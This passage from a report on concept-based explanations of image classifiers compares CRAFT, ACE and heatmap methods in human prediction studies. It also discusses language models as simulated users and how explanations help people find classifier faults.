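| Average accuracy (utility) | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
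| No explanation | 62% (1.00) | 75% (1.00) | 60% (1.00) |
| Best heatmap method for each task | 82% (1.34) | 85% (1.13) | 60% (1.00) |
| ACE | 71% (1.15) | 79% (1.05) | 47% (0.78) |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 85% (1.38) | 85% (1.12) | 53% (0.88) |
| CRAFT with concept heatmaps | 94% (1.53) | 86% (1.15) | 52% (0.87) |

CRAFT helped in the first two tasks. Its advantage was large for huskies and wolves, where adding heatmaps that locate each concept raised accuracy from 85% to 94%. People seem to benefit from knowing what the concept is and where it appears. For leaves, CRAFT was about one point better than the best heatmap method, which gave most of the improvement over no explanation without using concepts.

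The results for ACE show that a high score on a test of whether people recognise concepts can't replace a test of whether those concepts help people predict a model. ACE's examples were nearly perfect in the odd-one-out test, but they helped people predict the husky and wolf model less than the best heatmaps did. The two studies used different models and participants, so they don't prove that ACE's concepts were recognisable but unhelpful in the husky and wolf study.

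No method helped with the foxes, and people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than people who saw none. Perhaps this is because the two foxes share many features, so the concepts that are important for one class may do little to explain why the model chooses one fox over the other. Contrastive importance addresses this problem, but Visser and colleagues tested it only on the model, not with people. The explanations may also have given people more to remember without making the rule clearer.

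People's accuracy at predicting a model's answers needs to be compared with a careful baseline. If the model is right on 95% of the test images, a person who recognises the animals can predict 95% of its answers without knowing how it works. The informative images are the ones the model misclassifies.

### A language model as the participant

Studies of this kind are slow and expensive, which limits how many methods researchers can compare. *ConSim* (Poché et al., 2025) uses a language model as a simulated user. The language model receives a concept explanation and tries to predict the output of the model under study, so the score depends on both the concepts and how well the explanation communicates them.

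A language model that simulates a user can show whether an explanation contains information that helps predict the explained model's output. Researchers can use the same simulated user to test many dictionaries, wordings and importance scores. They also need to run the test without the explanation to measure its effect, because the language model may guess the most likely class from general knowledge.

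A good score doesn't show that people would succeed. A language model can use a full list of 25 concepts and their weights, whereas a person may remember only two or three. The model may also be given each concept in words, while a person has to work out what a set of image crops have in common. That step caused much of the difficulty in the ACE and ICE studies. A bad score could mean either that the explanation lacks the necessary information or that the language model failed to use it.

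Simulated users are therefore best for narrowing a long list of methods before a study with people. If simulated users and people rank the same few explanations in the same order, this supports using the language model for similar comparisons. It would not show that the explanations help people with a different task, such as finding a fault.

### Finding the model's errors

People can predict a model's decisions well without finding its faults, and vice versa. The evidence that concept explanations help people find errors consists mostly of cases that researchers chose themselves, such as the orange, the astronaut whom a network labelled "shovel", and the basketball jerseys.

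Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 basketball pictures they inspected in the training data. This plausibly explains why the network learned to rely on jerseys, and it doesn't depend on the concept scores. But nobody reports how many other surprising concepts the researchers checked without finding anything, so the examples don't show how often a suspicious concept leads to a real fault.

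The husky and wolf task comes closest to a controlled test. The model had a bias, and people who saw CRAFT's explanations correctly predicted its decisions 94% of the time, so many of them had probably worked out the rule. However, the benchmark scored only their predictions, not whether they could describe the bias. The fox task, which was about understanding mistakes, gave the opposite result.

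A direct test would be to train a classifier with a known fault, give some participants concept explanations and others only the predictions, and ask both groups what is wrong with the model. The test would also need classifiers without the fault. Otherwise, people who blame the background in every model would appear good at finding errors.
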